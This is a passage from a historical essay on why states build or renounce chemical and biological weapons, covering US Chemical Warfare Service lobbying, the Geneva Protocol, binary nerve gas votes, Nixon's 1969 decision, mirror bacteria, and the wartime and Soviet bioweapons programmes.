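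The service also argued that gas warfare was bound to return and that any other branch of the army would neglect it. According to Army Chemical Review, the magazine of the army's current chemical branch, Congress agreed and made the service permanent in 1920.

Fries then went looking for civilian uses:

- Insecticides were the main success, even though the Department of Agriculture was sceptical at first.
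- Attempts to break up crow roosts and to keep barnacles off boats failed.
- The Post Office politely declined to commit itself to safes that would release gas on burglars.
- Army doctors claimed that chlorine cured colds. President Coolidge sat in a gas chamber for 45 minutes in 1924 and said he felt better, and the service went on to treat 23 senators and 146 members of the House. The University of Minnesota then ran a controlled trial, in which patients recovered just as quickly without the gas.

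Fries wanted a dual use for gas mainly as a reason to keep a military budget.

The campaign had limits. Faith concludes that Americans came to tolerate the service but never to like chemical weapons. The service's budget averaged only about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s. A determined agency could apparently survive without an obvious enemy, but it could not grow much.

### The Senate and the Geneva Protocol

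The service was more successful at stopping a treaty. At Geneva in 1925 the US delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Other delegates objected that this would be unfair to countries that could not make their own, and the conference agreed to ban the use of gas instead. The Senate seemed likely to approve, since in 1922 it had voted 72–0 for a treaty with a similar ban. That treaty never took effect because France objected to an unrelated clause on submarines.

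This time opponents had about 18 months between signature and vote, compared with only seven weeks in 1922. More than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles in August 1925, called the ban a menace to national safety, according to a news cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime chemical service. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, asked Coolidge to drop the protocol, according to *Poison Gas* in Papers Past. The Legion's leaders may not have spoken for its members, though. In a speech reproduced by Alexander Street, a publisher of historical documents, one Legion member who supported the treaty said he could get 90% of the members at any post to vote for it.

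Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised several administrations on chemical weapons, describes in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* a large lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, that existed solely to prevent ratification. Supporters had no comparable lobby. They read out a letter in which General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, warned that gas might one day poison whole populations. Opponents, led by the chairman of the Senate's military committee, replied with casualty statistics and letters from officers. In December 1926 the administration saw that it could not get the two-thirds majority it needed and withdrew the protocol without a vote. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

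The rivalry view does not easily explain this episode. Because the protocol banned only the use of gas, the United States could have ratified it and still been ready to retaliate. Most of the major powers ratified it before the Second World War, including European states that neighboured their potential enemies, though Japan, like the United States, did not. The people responsible for national defence as a whole mostly favoured the treaty, and its supporters told the Senate that the War Department backed it. The strongest opposition within the army came from the Chemical Warfare Service, which had the most to lose.

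Even so, the lobby may not have been decisive. Meselson also quotes a later American diplomat, Benjamin Cohen, who blamed a retreat into isolationism and a fear of treaties from Geneva. Coolidge did little to prepare the Senate, and his annual message two days before the debate did not mention the protocol. NTI, a foundation that works on weapons of mass destruction, says more simply that lobbying by the service and the chemical industry kept the treaty from a vote. In either case, the reasons were mostly domestic.

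Presidents also had trouble getting rid of the service. In 1937 Congress passed a bill to rename it the "Chemical Corps". Roosevelt vetoed the bill, explaining in his *Letter to the Senate on Chemicals in Warfare* (1937) that he did not want to "aggrandize or make permanent" a bureau he hoped to abolish. He conceded that national defence required some study of chemical weapons. Congress approved the new name in 1946, the year after he died.

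### The fight over binary weapons

President Nixon halted US production of chemical weapons in 1969. By 1980 the army wanted a new "binary" type, made of two less dangerous components that could be stored separately. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical warfare plant advanced in House vote* (1980) reported that the House voted that September to build a plant for these weapons at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, although the Carter administration said this was contrary to US military policy. The House approved $19 million for equipment and shells, and the Senate approved $3.5 million for construction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* (1980).

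Local politics may explain why Congress voted for a weapon the administration did not want, but so may wider support for military spending. Pine Bluff already had an arsenal, which a congressman and the town's mayor had sought during the Second World War to help a depressed economy, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Pine Bluff Arsenal*. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan nine months before the vote, however, and many members of Congress wanted more military spending of every kind.

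The Reagan administration wanted binary chemical weapons and asked for $54 million to begin production in fiscal 1983. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983) records the arguments at a hearing in May 1982. Meselson testified that the artillery stockpile was already large enough for a 30-day, full-scale war in Europe, and that new shells could eventually cost more than a billion dollars. He said the Joint Chiefs' requirement for Europe was about 19,000 tons of chemical agent, and he saw no justification for that figure. Senator Jake Garn replied that the new weapons would replace old ones and be easier to transport. However, no NATO ally had offered to take them, and the Netherlands and Norway had refused.

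Opponents included politicians from Arkansas, the state that would get the work. Ed Bethune, a Republican congressman, tried to bar the money in July 1982, according to *97th Congress > House > Vote 546* (1982), an entry in Voteview's database of congressional votes. He later asked Congress's auditors whether the Pentagon had concealed failed tests of the Bigeye, a binary bomb. David Pryor, a Democratic senator, proposed limits on binary weapons in 1985 and 1986.

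The votes were so close that Vice-President George Bush twice broke a tie in the Senate in 1983, the second time in November (NZPA-Reuter, *Cash for nerve gas*). In June 1985 the House finally agreed to production, on conditions that included a formal request from the NATO allies (Stars and Stripes, *House oks chemical weapons production*, 1985).

| Date | Decision | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
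| May 1982 | Senate sets aside a plan to buy protective equipment instead | 49–45 | Voteview |
| June 1983 | House rejects a compromise on a $114.6 million request | 202–216 | Voteview |
| July 1983 | Senate authorises $130 million | Tie, broken by Bush | The Christian Science Monitor |
| November 1983 | Senate restores $124 million | 46–46, broken by Bush | Voteview; NZPA-Reuter |
| June 1985 | House allows production after two years, with conditions | 229–196 | Stars and Stripes |
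| August 1986 | Senate splits over limits on the Bigeye | 50–50 | Voteview |
| August 1986 | House votes to bar purchases until October 1987 | 210–209 | Voteview |

In between, Congress had barred binary purchases for fiscal 1985 and demanded an outside review. Reagan (1985) said in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Final Report* that the review commission had heard more than 75 people in two months. The commission recommended production, and the House vote came six days after Reagan sent the report. But that October the House Appropriations Committee narrowly voted to delete all the money again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Delete Chemical Weapons Funds* (1985). Production began in December 1987 and stopped in 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to end it.

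Neither view explains this record very well. If local jobs had decided the matter, Arkansas politicians should have led the campaign for the plant. An explanation based on the Soviet threat implies that support followed the evidence about Soviet weapons, but there was little new evidence. Meselson testified that nobody knew whether the Soviet stockpile was larger or smaller than the American one. The threat was nevertheless real, since Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, compared with about 28,000 for the United States.

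### Who decides what counts as a threat

A defender of the rivalry view can reply that governments respond to the threats they perceive, even if they sometimes misjudge them. Supporters of binary weapons argued this way. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983) claimed that gas warfare breaks out only against forces too weak to retaliate, and that the American arsenal was decaying while the Soviet threat remained. On this account, the services sought funding in response to a foreign threat and did not create the demand themselves.

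Proponents of the domestic view reply that the services also shape perceptions of the threat. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, still gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles after the supposed missile gap had been discredited. On chemical weapons, Meselson complained that officials gave Congress worst-case interpretations based on flimsy evidence. *Chemical Warfare* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that most arguments on the subject had no empirical basis.

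Congress wrote the military's estimate of its needs into law. When it ordered the destruction of the old stockpile, it allowed a delay if the Pentagon fell behind in acquiring enough binary weapons. OpenJurist's *50 USC 1521* defines "enough" as the number needed to meet the armed forces' requirements, as the Joint Chiefs had defined them on 30 September 1985.

This answer goes too far if any sign of fear counts as evidence that an agency created the fear, because then no evidence could support the rivalry view. Agencies also don't always exaggerate threats. Wohlstetter's figures show that US defence secretaries usually predicted too few Soviet missiles and bombers, whereas a Pentagon trying to inflate the threat would be expected to predict too many.

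The services probably influence the response to a threat more than whether people believe in it. Meselson accepted that the United States had to assume a substantial Soviet chemical capability, but he wanted to spend the money on protective equipment and training. The Senate faced almost exactly that choice in May 1982 and chose the weapons by four votes. Most of the money went to protection anyway. According to GAO, the Pentagon's chemical warfare budget grew from $111 million in 1978 to a request of $1.27 billion for 1986, of which $936 million was for defence against chemical attack. The Soviet threat can explain why the total grew so much, but not why the administration kept asking for new nerve gas weapons that half of Congress thought unnecessary.

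## The view that states can decline a weapon

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. No treaty required this, and the country had no way to inspect Soviet laboratories. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had finally produced results. People who hold the restraint view treat this as the leading example of a state declining a weapon it could have kept.

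They give three reasons why a state might do this:

- The weapon is of little use. It may be unreliable, or another weapon may do the same job better.
- A norm makes it shameful. Leaders may think it is wrong to use it, or expect to lose allies and public support if they do.
- Renouncing it discourages poorer states from copying it. A country with an expensive arsenal gains little by showing everyone else how to build a cheap one.

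These reasons lead to different predictions. If a state gave up a weapon only because it was useless, it should want the weapon back once someone makes it useful. A state that gave it up because of a norm should still refuse it. A state worried that others will copy its weapons should give up cheap ones first and care a lot about whether other states give them up too.

### The review Nixon ordered

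Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of both. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, the Vietnam War had already drawn public attention to them. Scientists were among the critics, and more than 5,000 signed a petition, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012). Matthew Meselson, who later testified against binary weapons, had been a colleague of Henry Kissinger at Harvard. He gave Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use.

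Nixon's science advisers came to a similar view that summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, passed the recommendations on to Kissinger in October and urged him to publicise any decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

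The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, summarised the official review in late October. They thought that biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The effects were hard to predict or confine. A state under attack might not notice for some time, and its counterattack would be slow to work. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add nothing. The staff set out four options:

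1. Keep a full capability, including lethal weapons.
2. Keep only weapons that incapacitate people.
3. Do research for both attack and defence, but keep no weapons.
4. Do research for defence only.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the fourth option. The staff called the political consequences of the first option unacceptable, so they were judging the weapons on political as well as military grounds.

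### The meeting of 18 November

The council met a week before the announcement. According to the minutes, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), Nixon began by calling the subject unpleasant and saying they had "little real knowledge" of it. The CIA director's notes for the meeting described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited.

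General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He said their main value was deterrence, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. Nobody could verify what weapons an enemy had. Keeping them was also cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production in 30 days, but if it closed, reopening it would take two or three years.

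DuBridge replied that retaliation with germs would take weeks and that scientists did not know how an outbreak would spread. Wheeler then conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Laird later said that biological weapons did not deter anyone.

Wheeler himself told the meeting that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and it could do that without biological weapons of its own. Lewis Strauss's 1949 reasoning about the hydrogen bomb would have favored keeping the biological weapons, since they cost very little and the Soviet Union might well have had them too. But Strauss assumed that a state without the weapon would be helpless against a rival that had it.

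Laird had another reason to renounce biological weapons. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and he thought the country was close to losing its chemical weapons as a result. He wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped the two together. Renouncing biological weapons was therefore partly a way to protect chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more. The domestic view can explain this motive at least as well as the restraint view can. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

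The argument about poorer states is harder to find in the record, although it was certainly available. The council's staff noted that the agents were fairly inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could produce them, and Meselson was among those who thought the United States should not pioneer a weapon that others could easily copy. Yet Kissinger's paper for Nixon did not list this among the arguments for giving the weapons up. Nixon came closest to it in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), when he said he hoped other nations would follow the American example. He mainly emphasised that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable, might be uncontrollable and could include global epidemics.

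### Toxins, stocks and laboratories

Kissinger signed the formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It limited the biological programme to defensive research, but allowed scientists to study the offensive side as far as was necessary to develop defences. It also committed the administration to support the principles of a British draft treaty, which became the basis of the BWC.

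The order didn't make clear whether it covered toxins, which come from living things but are not alive and cannot reproduce. They could be counted as biological weapons, which Nixon had just renounced, or as chemical ones, which he had kept. At a meeting on the subject in January 1970, Kissinger had to ask what a toxin was. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing and stockpiling toxins by any method. Laird's department favoured research into making them chemically, which the United States could not yet do. Meselson circulated a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", that month, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. In February Nixon renounced toxin weapons however they were made, and limited the programme to defensive research.

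The US military destroyed its biological stocks in 1971 and 1972, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Pentagon planned to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to give the health department its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the Pine Bluff plant. Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. At the November meeting, Nixon had suggested moving some of the work to the health department because the government would still get the information it needed, and he added that this "relaxes the scientists."

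In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had disobeyed orders by secretly keeping a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The Soviet Union did not follow the American example either, and its leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971.

### How gas became shameful

The 1969 decision rested mostly on the claim that biological weapons were of little use. Chemical weapons are a better test of whether a norm can restrain states, because armies have often thought gas would be useful.

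Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the norm against gas owes a lot to luck. He set out the argument in *Norms and Deterrence* with Nina Tannenwald, who studies the similar norm against nuclear weapons. Their account begins with an 1899 conference at The Hague that banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and delegates agreed to the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. The ban failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but it gave later negotiators a precedent, so they could present each new ban as repeating an old rule.

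After the war, chemical firms and the American and British gas services exaggerated how terrible future gas attacks would be, to win tariffs and keep their budgets. The public believed them and, contrary to their aims, wanted gas banned. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a treaty that completely banned its use. The Senate approved the treaty in 1922, and diplomats reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol.

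Price traces the norm's growth through the excuses states make. Germany defended its use of chlorine in 1915 by saying gas was no crueller than shells. Senator David Reed said much the same when he opposed the Geneva Protocol. But Italy, which used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s, did not claim that gas was humane. Iraq denied using it until the last year of the war, and then said it supported the general ban but had a right to defend itself. According to BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price's view is that the longer states had gas without using it, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it.

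After a large gas attack in Syria in 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the outcry had strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons, partly because both sides denied responsibility. This argument risks circularity, because the norm looks strong whether states obey it or break it and lie. Denial may also show only that a government fears punishment. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that the threatened Western military strikes never came and that prosecutions seemed unlikely. The denials are good evidence that governments know what others think of gas, but weaker evidence that the norm stops a government that badly wants to use it.

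### Why armies hardly used gas in the Second World War

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia led many people to expect it in the next European war. Japan used gas in China, but the main armies in Europe and the Pacific did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Historians usually give three explanations: each side feared retaliation, armies were not ready for gas warfare, and governments disliked it.

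Fear of retaliation has often deterred chemical attacks. Wheeler told the 1969 meeting that no country had ever been the first to use chemical weapons against an enemy that had them. Ethiopia could not respond in kind when Italy used them, and China could do little when Japan did. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides warned that they would retaliate.

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear played a part but think it needs explaining. People also had reason to dread firebombing, yet the prospect of retaliation didn't stop either side from firebombing cities. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas frightened leaders more because politicians had spent decades treating it as a weapon that civilised countries did not use. They make a similar point about unprepared armies. If officers neglected gas because it was illegal and unpopular, the norm had already done much to prevent its use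 before the war began.

Lack of preparation doesn't explain American behaviour very well. Mauroni notes that Franklin Roosevelt's administration oversaw the largest increase in chemical weapons development and production in US history, although Roosevelt firmly opposed using the weapons except as a deterrent. By the later part of the war, the United States had plenty of gas, but Roosevelt did not want to use it first.

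In Europe, fear of retaliation and dislike of gas both encouraged restraint, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Price and Tannenwald therefore look for wars in which one side could have used gas without risking retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam. Fear of such retaliation can't explain restraint in these wars, though other things might, such as concern about allies or a wider war. The United States used tear gas and herbicides extensively in Vietnam, so its restraint applied mainly to lethal gas.

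### Whether restraint has ever been costly

Sceptics reply that states give up only the weapons they do not want. To refute this, one would need a case that met several conditions:

- The weapon worked, and the state had it or could soon get it.
- Military leaders expected it to win battles or save their soldiers' lives.
- The enemy could not reply in kind.
- No other weapon did the job as well.
- Leaders refused it anyway, and their country paid a price.

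The 1969 decision does not meet them. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter the same attacks, and even the Joint Chiefs had little enthusiasm for biological weapons. On the same day, Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept a stockpile for retaliation, as the chiefs wanted. He exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American troops were using in Vietnam. The United States gave up each weapon roughly to the extent that its military could do without it, which is what the sceptics would expect. Nixon overruled the chiefs on toxins, but they thought only one of the toxins in the stockpile was worth developing.

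Mauroni, who ran a US Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, thinks the United States lost a military option when it gave up chemical and biological weapons. In his view, they offered a step between conventional and nuclear war, and helped US forces that expected to be outnumbered. Even if he is right, nobody can say how much the country lost, because it never had to fight the war in which that option would have mattered.

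The American decision not to use gas against Japan comes closer to a case of a state declining a useful weapon. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and that there was no threat of retaliation in kind. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking one of those islands, Iwo Jima, in early 1945. The Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States, which had not ratified it. If gas would have saved many of those men, the United States held back even though doing so meant many more American deaths.

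But the claim that there was no threat of retaliation is too strong. Japan had gas and could have used more of it in China, an American ally. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, a gas war in the Pacific might also have spread to Europe. The Pacific war then lasted only about three more months, and the atomic bomb gave Washington another way to end it. So the case meets most of the conditions for no more than a few months. It is also hard to call this general moral restraint, because American bombers were burning down Japanese cities in the same months.

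Price and Tannenwald answer the sceptics better by arguing that a norm can change what states want. Armed forces have often judged gas useful, so its uselessness can't fully explain the ban. But if officers expect politicians to forbid a weapon, they have less reason to train with it or plan around it, and over time they want it less. The political damage that Nixon's staff called unacceptable worked in a similar way. The claim that "states give up only what they do not want" is therefore true of many cases, but it weakens the restraint view less than it seems to. If norms work this way, the best time to decline a weapon is probably before any army relies on it.

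### Declining a technology before it exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things consistently use one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists worried that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

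They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, even in a secure laboratory, and funders not to pay for the work. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and had assumed it would be harmless. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published the same day, describes the field as small, poorly funded and, at its existing pace, decades from success. Few people had jobs or contracts to lose, unlike in the nerve gas programmes that Congress fought over in the 1980s.

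Several funders in the United States responded fairly quickly, confirming that they would not fund attempts to create mirror life or telling grant holders to avoid work that would enable it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists behind the warning do not believe that anyone is currently trying to make mirror bacteria.

Governments have been slower to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. There is some precedent for this order, since researchers earlier paused their own virus experiments and US government rules followed (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*). In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing (Science Focus).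 At a debate in Geneva that year, diplomats and scientists were still discussing what the rules should be. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation that organised the debate, argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

The main disagreement is about where to draw those lines. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful drugs because they last longer in the body. The UN advisers consider the risk from them low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, according to United Nations University. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026) that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too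 early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Some critics also doubt the danger itself. The American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system and existing drugs might counter mirror organisms.

States have had little to lose from this restraint so far. NTI's *Risky Business* cites mirror life's lack of practical benefit as one reason to set limits early, and no army is known to want mirror life. States would have more to lose if the limits covered the molecules that drug developers want, or if a government came to believe that a rival was secretly building mirror bacteria.

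## Biological weapons and whether the feared rivals were real

During the Second World War, Britain, Canada and the United States built biological weapons programmes because they thought Germany had one. Germany did very little such work. The two large programmes of the time belonged to Japan and the Soviet Union, and the Allies knew little about either. Thirty years later, Soviet scientists expanded their programme while their superiors wrongly told them that the Americans were secretly doing the same.

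### German sabotage, 1915 to 1918

Germany was the first state to use germs in a modern war, and it did so when no rival had a biological weapons programme. From 1915 its agents infected horses, mules and other livestock in countries supplying the Allies. *The Tyranny of Experts* (Nordmann, 2008), a dissertation on how the early programmes began, lists the United States, Argentina, Romania, Norway and possibly Spain as targets.

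The German general staff's 1902 handbook on land war had ruled out spreading infectious disease. Officers may have thought that this rule didn't cover sabotage in neutral countries. After the war, Germany's lawyer at a claims commission said that nobody's life had been in danger because anthrax was harmless to people, which is false.

The rivalry view explains why Germany wanted to deprive its enemies of draught animals, but not why it used germs, since no enemy was using them. The domestic view doesn't explain the use of germs either, because Nordmann found no record of a German research programme behind the sabotage, and so no laboratory that could have lobbied for it.

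### The Soviet start in 1928

According to Leitenberg, no other country had a biological weapons programme when the Soviet Union began one in 1928, and neither Germany nor the United States was then its enemy.

The Soviet Union had recent experience of disease in war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites an estimate of 20 to 30 million typhus cases between 1918 and 1922, about 10% of them fatal. German gas had also hit Russian troops hard in the First World War, and in 1925 the Red Army set up a Military Chemical Agency under Yakov Fishman. He opened a small biological laboratory in Moscow, and in 1928 he told the head of the armed forces that germ warfare was feasible and proposed how to organise it. A secret decree then ordered a programme and put Fishman's agency in charge.

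This case seems to fit the domestic view better than the rivalry view. A specialist branch proposed a weapon and got the job of developing it, much as Zuckerman said happened in Britain. The case is also an exception to Evangelista's finding that Soviet weapons usually began with an order from the top after the Americans had moved first. Fishman's plan covered defence as well as attack, so Soviet officers presumably thought an enemy might use germs one day, but according to Leitenberg they could cite no enemy programme.

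The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol in the same year. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Moscow read the treaty only as a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs if its enemies did. This annoyed his colleagues, who wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

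### The German programme that the Allies feared

British intelligence had received reports of Soviet "bacteriological bombs" as early as 1924, but the public scare was about Germany. In July 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published extracts from what he said were secret German papers. They described plans to attack cities from the air with gas and bacteria, and rehearsals in Paris with harmless microbes. One page gave a count of 1,124,781 bacterial colonies, which seems too precise for what were supposedly hurried field notes.

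The magazine's editor admitted that he could not verify the papers and quoted an Italian proverb meaning that if the story wasn't true, it was well invented. Steed never produced the originals for public inspection, and his executor thought he might have destroyed them in 1939. Nordmann suspects that the papers were forged, though probably not by Steed, who was not a biologist.

The British government took the story seriously enough to consult three leading bacteriologists. They did not vouch for the papers, but said that any such experiments by a state would look much like the ones Steed described. In France, a book on germ warfare offered no guarantee that the papers were genuine but said there was no right to doubt them. Lewis Strauss later made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb, treating the rival's ability to build the weapon as if it were evidence that it was doing so.

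Zilinskas dates the start of Britain's programme to 1937. Canada began to consider one soon afterwards, and the United States followed in 1943. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* attributes the American decision to an intelligence judgement, found after the war to be wrong, that Germany had a programme. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* also calls the British concerns "erroneous". The three countries pooled their work and spent heavily on it. According to UNIDIR (2000), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, they produced no usable weapon beyond a limited British ability to retaliate against German cattle.

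Zilinskas says Germany had no offensive biological weapons programme and at most a rudimentary defensive one. Hitler ordered in May 1942 that research be strictly defensive, and repeated the order in March 1943. Geissler and Guillemin, in *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II*, conclude from the archives that he forbade the development of biological weapons and consistently kept to the Geneva Protocol.

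The biologist Klaus Reinhardt found research records from an SS institute at the Dachau concentration camp and argued that they confirmed an offensive German research programme. The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* contrasts his claim with Erhard Geissler's earlier work, which found no such programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Geographic* (2014) reports that Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, was not convinced that the Dachau work was offensive. Kurt Blome, who coordinated German biological research, told American interrogators that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had instructed him to develop an offensive capability without Hitler's approval. Blome said that Soviet troops captured the laboratory before he could begin, but he was a prisoner and may have been protecting himself.

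Even if Reinhardt and Blome were right, the German work was small and scattered. Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* accepts that some research continued despite Hitler's decision, but says Germany never tried to match what the Allies had. The Allies' reason for arming was therefore sincere but mostly wrong. This supports the rivalry view as an explanation of why governments act, but does much less to show that the spending was necessary.

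Hitler's ban is also hard to reconcile with the rivalry view, because Germany had good evidence that others were working on germ weapons. It captured several French laboratories in 1940, and Nordmann reports Geissler's view that knowledge of foreign research prompted what work the Germans did. A government that reasoned as Strauss did would have started a large programme. Hitler's reasons remain unclear. People have speculated that he was influenced by being gassed in the First World War or by a phobia of microbes, but neither is the sort of norm that proponents of the restraint view usually have in mind.

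### Japan's programme

Japan's programme was real and large. General Ishii's Unit 731 worked on biological weapons from 1932 until 1945. Its headquarters were in occupied Manchuria, a few hundred kilometres from the Soviet border. The unit experimented on prisoners, and Japanese forces spread plague and cholera in Chinese cities. NTI puts the casualties at up to several hundred thousand, most of them Chinese. Zilinskas considers Japan's programme the only one of the period that approached the Soviet programme in size.

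Of the six countries Nordmann studied, Japan was apparently the only one that did not explain its biological weapons programme by pointing to a rival's, even though the neighbouring Soviet Union was developing the same weapons. Japan's programme was partly a response to the Geneva Protocol, presumably because the ban suggested that the weapons were worth having.

Japan also used its biological weapons mainly against China, which had none. Staff whom the Red Army captured in 1945 described a 1941 plan to use plague against Soviet troops, but Japan never carried it out.

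### Two programmes after the war

The wartime Allies made the kind of mistaken start that Koubi describes, but the Soviet Union, not Germany, was the country that responded. It already had a programme, which had spent the war largely on vaccines and other defences. Zilinskas gives three reasons why the offensive side grew again in the late 1940s:

- Soviet troops overran Unit 731's headquarters, and the prisoners' accounts gave Soviet leaders an idea of what such weapons could do.
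- Theodor Rosebury, a scientist from the American programme, published an article and a book about germ warfare. Some former Soviet weapons scientists called these the main reason for the build-up.
- Moscow learned of the joint American, British and Canadian programme.

The United States kept its biological weapons programme until 1969. The programme's original purpose was to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The Soviet programme gave the United States a real rival in place of the imaginary German one, but American officials had little evidence of this and did not know much more than they had known about Germany. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme describes US intelligence on the subject before 1972 as "relatively thin".

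Soviet leaders had better information, partly because American officials were careless about what they published. In August 1967 a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a successful American chemical and biological programme and called for preparations to match it. The American programme did exist, so this is one of the clearer cases for the rivalry view. But the evidence for the decree is slight. Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst, found a reference to it in the index of a closed Russian archive but could not get the text.

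Soviet officials' public statements do not show what they believed. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost continuous Soviet campaign from 1949 until 1988 that falsely claimed the United States was using biological weapons.

### Why Moscow expanded as Washington stopped

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was achieving so little that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons: senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was in a bad state because of Trofim Lysenko. Lysenko was an agronomist who rejected modern genetics and, with the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, kept it out of Soviet teaching and research until 1964. Most Soviet microbiologists still did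 not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

Officers in both countries had similar doubts at about the same time. Nixon gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the BWC.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the enlarged programme. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did some real pharmaceutical work. NTI estimates that about 65,000 people worked in the complex, 30,000 to 40,000 of them at Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a total of 70,000, a figure from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Outsiders have never been able to check these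 numbers against Soviet records.

Zilinskas credits two men above all with the expansion. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West and could see that genetic engineering would leave Soviet biology even further behind. The quickest way to get money for it was to "play the military card" by telling leaders that the Americans were likely to turn the new techniques into weapons and that the Soviet Union must do so too. In a possibly apocryphal remark, colleagues recalled him saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several also said he had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted influence, and money for scientists he favoured.

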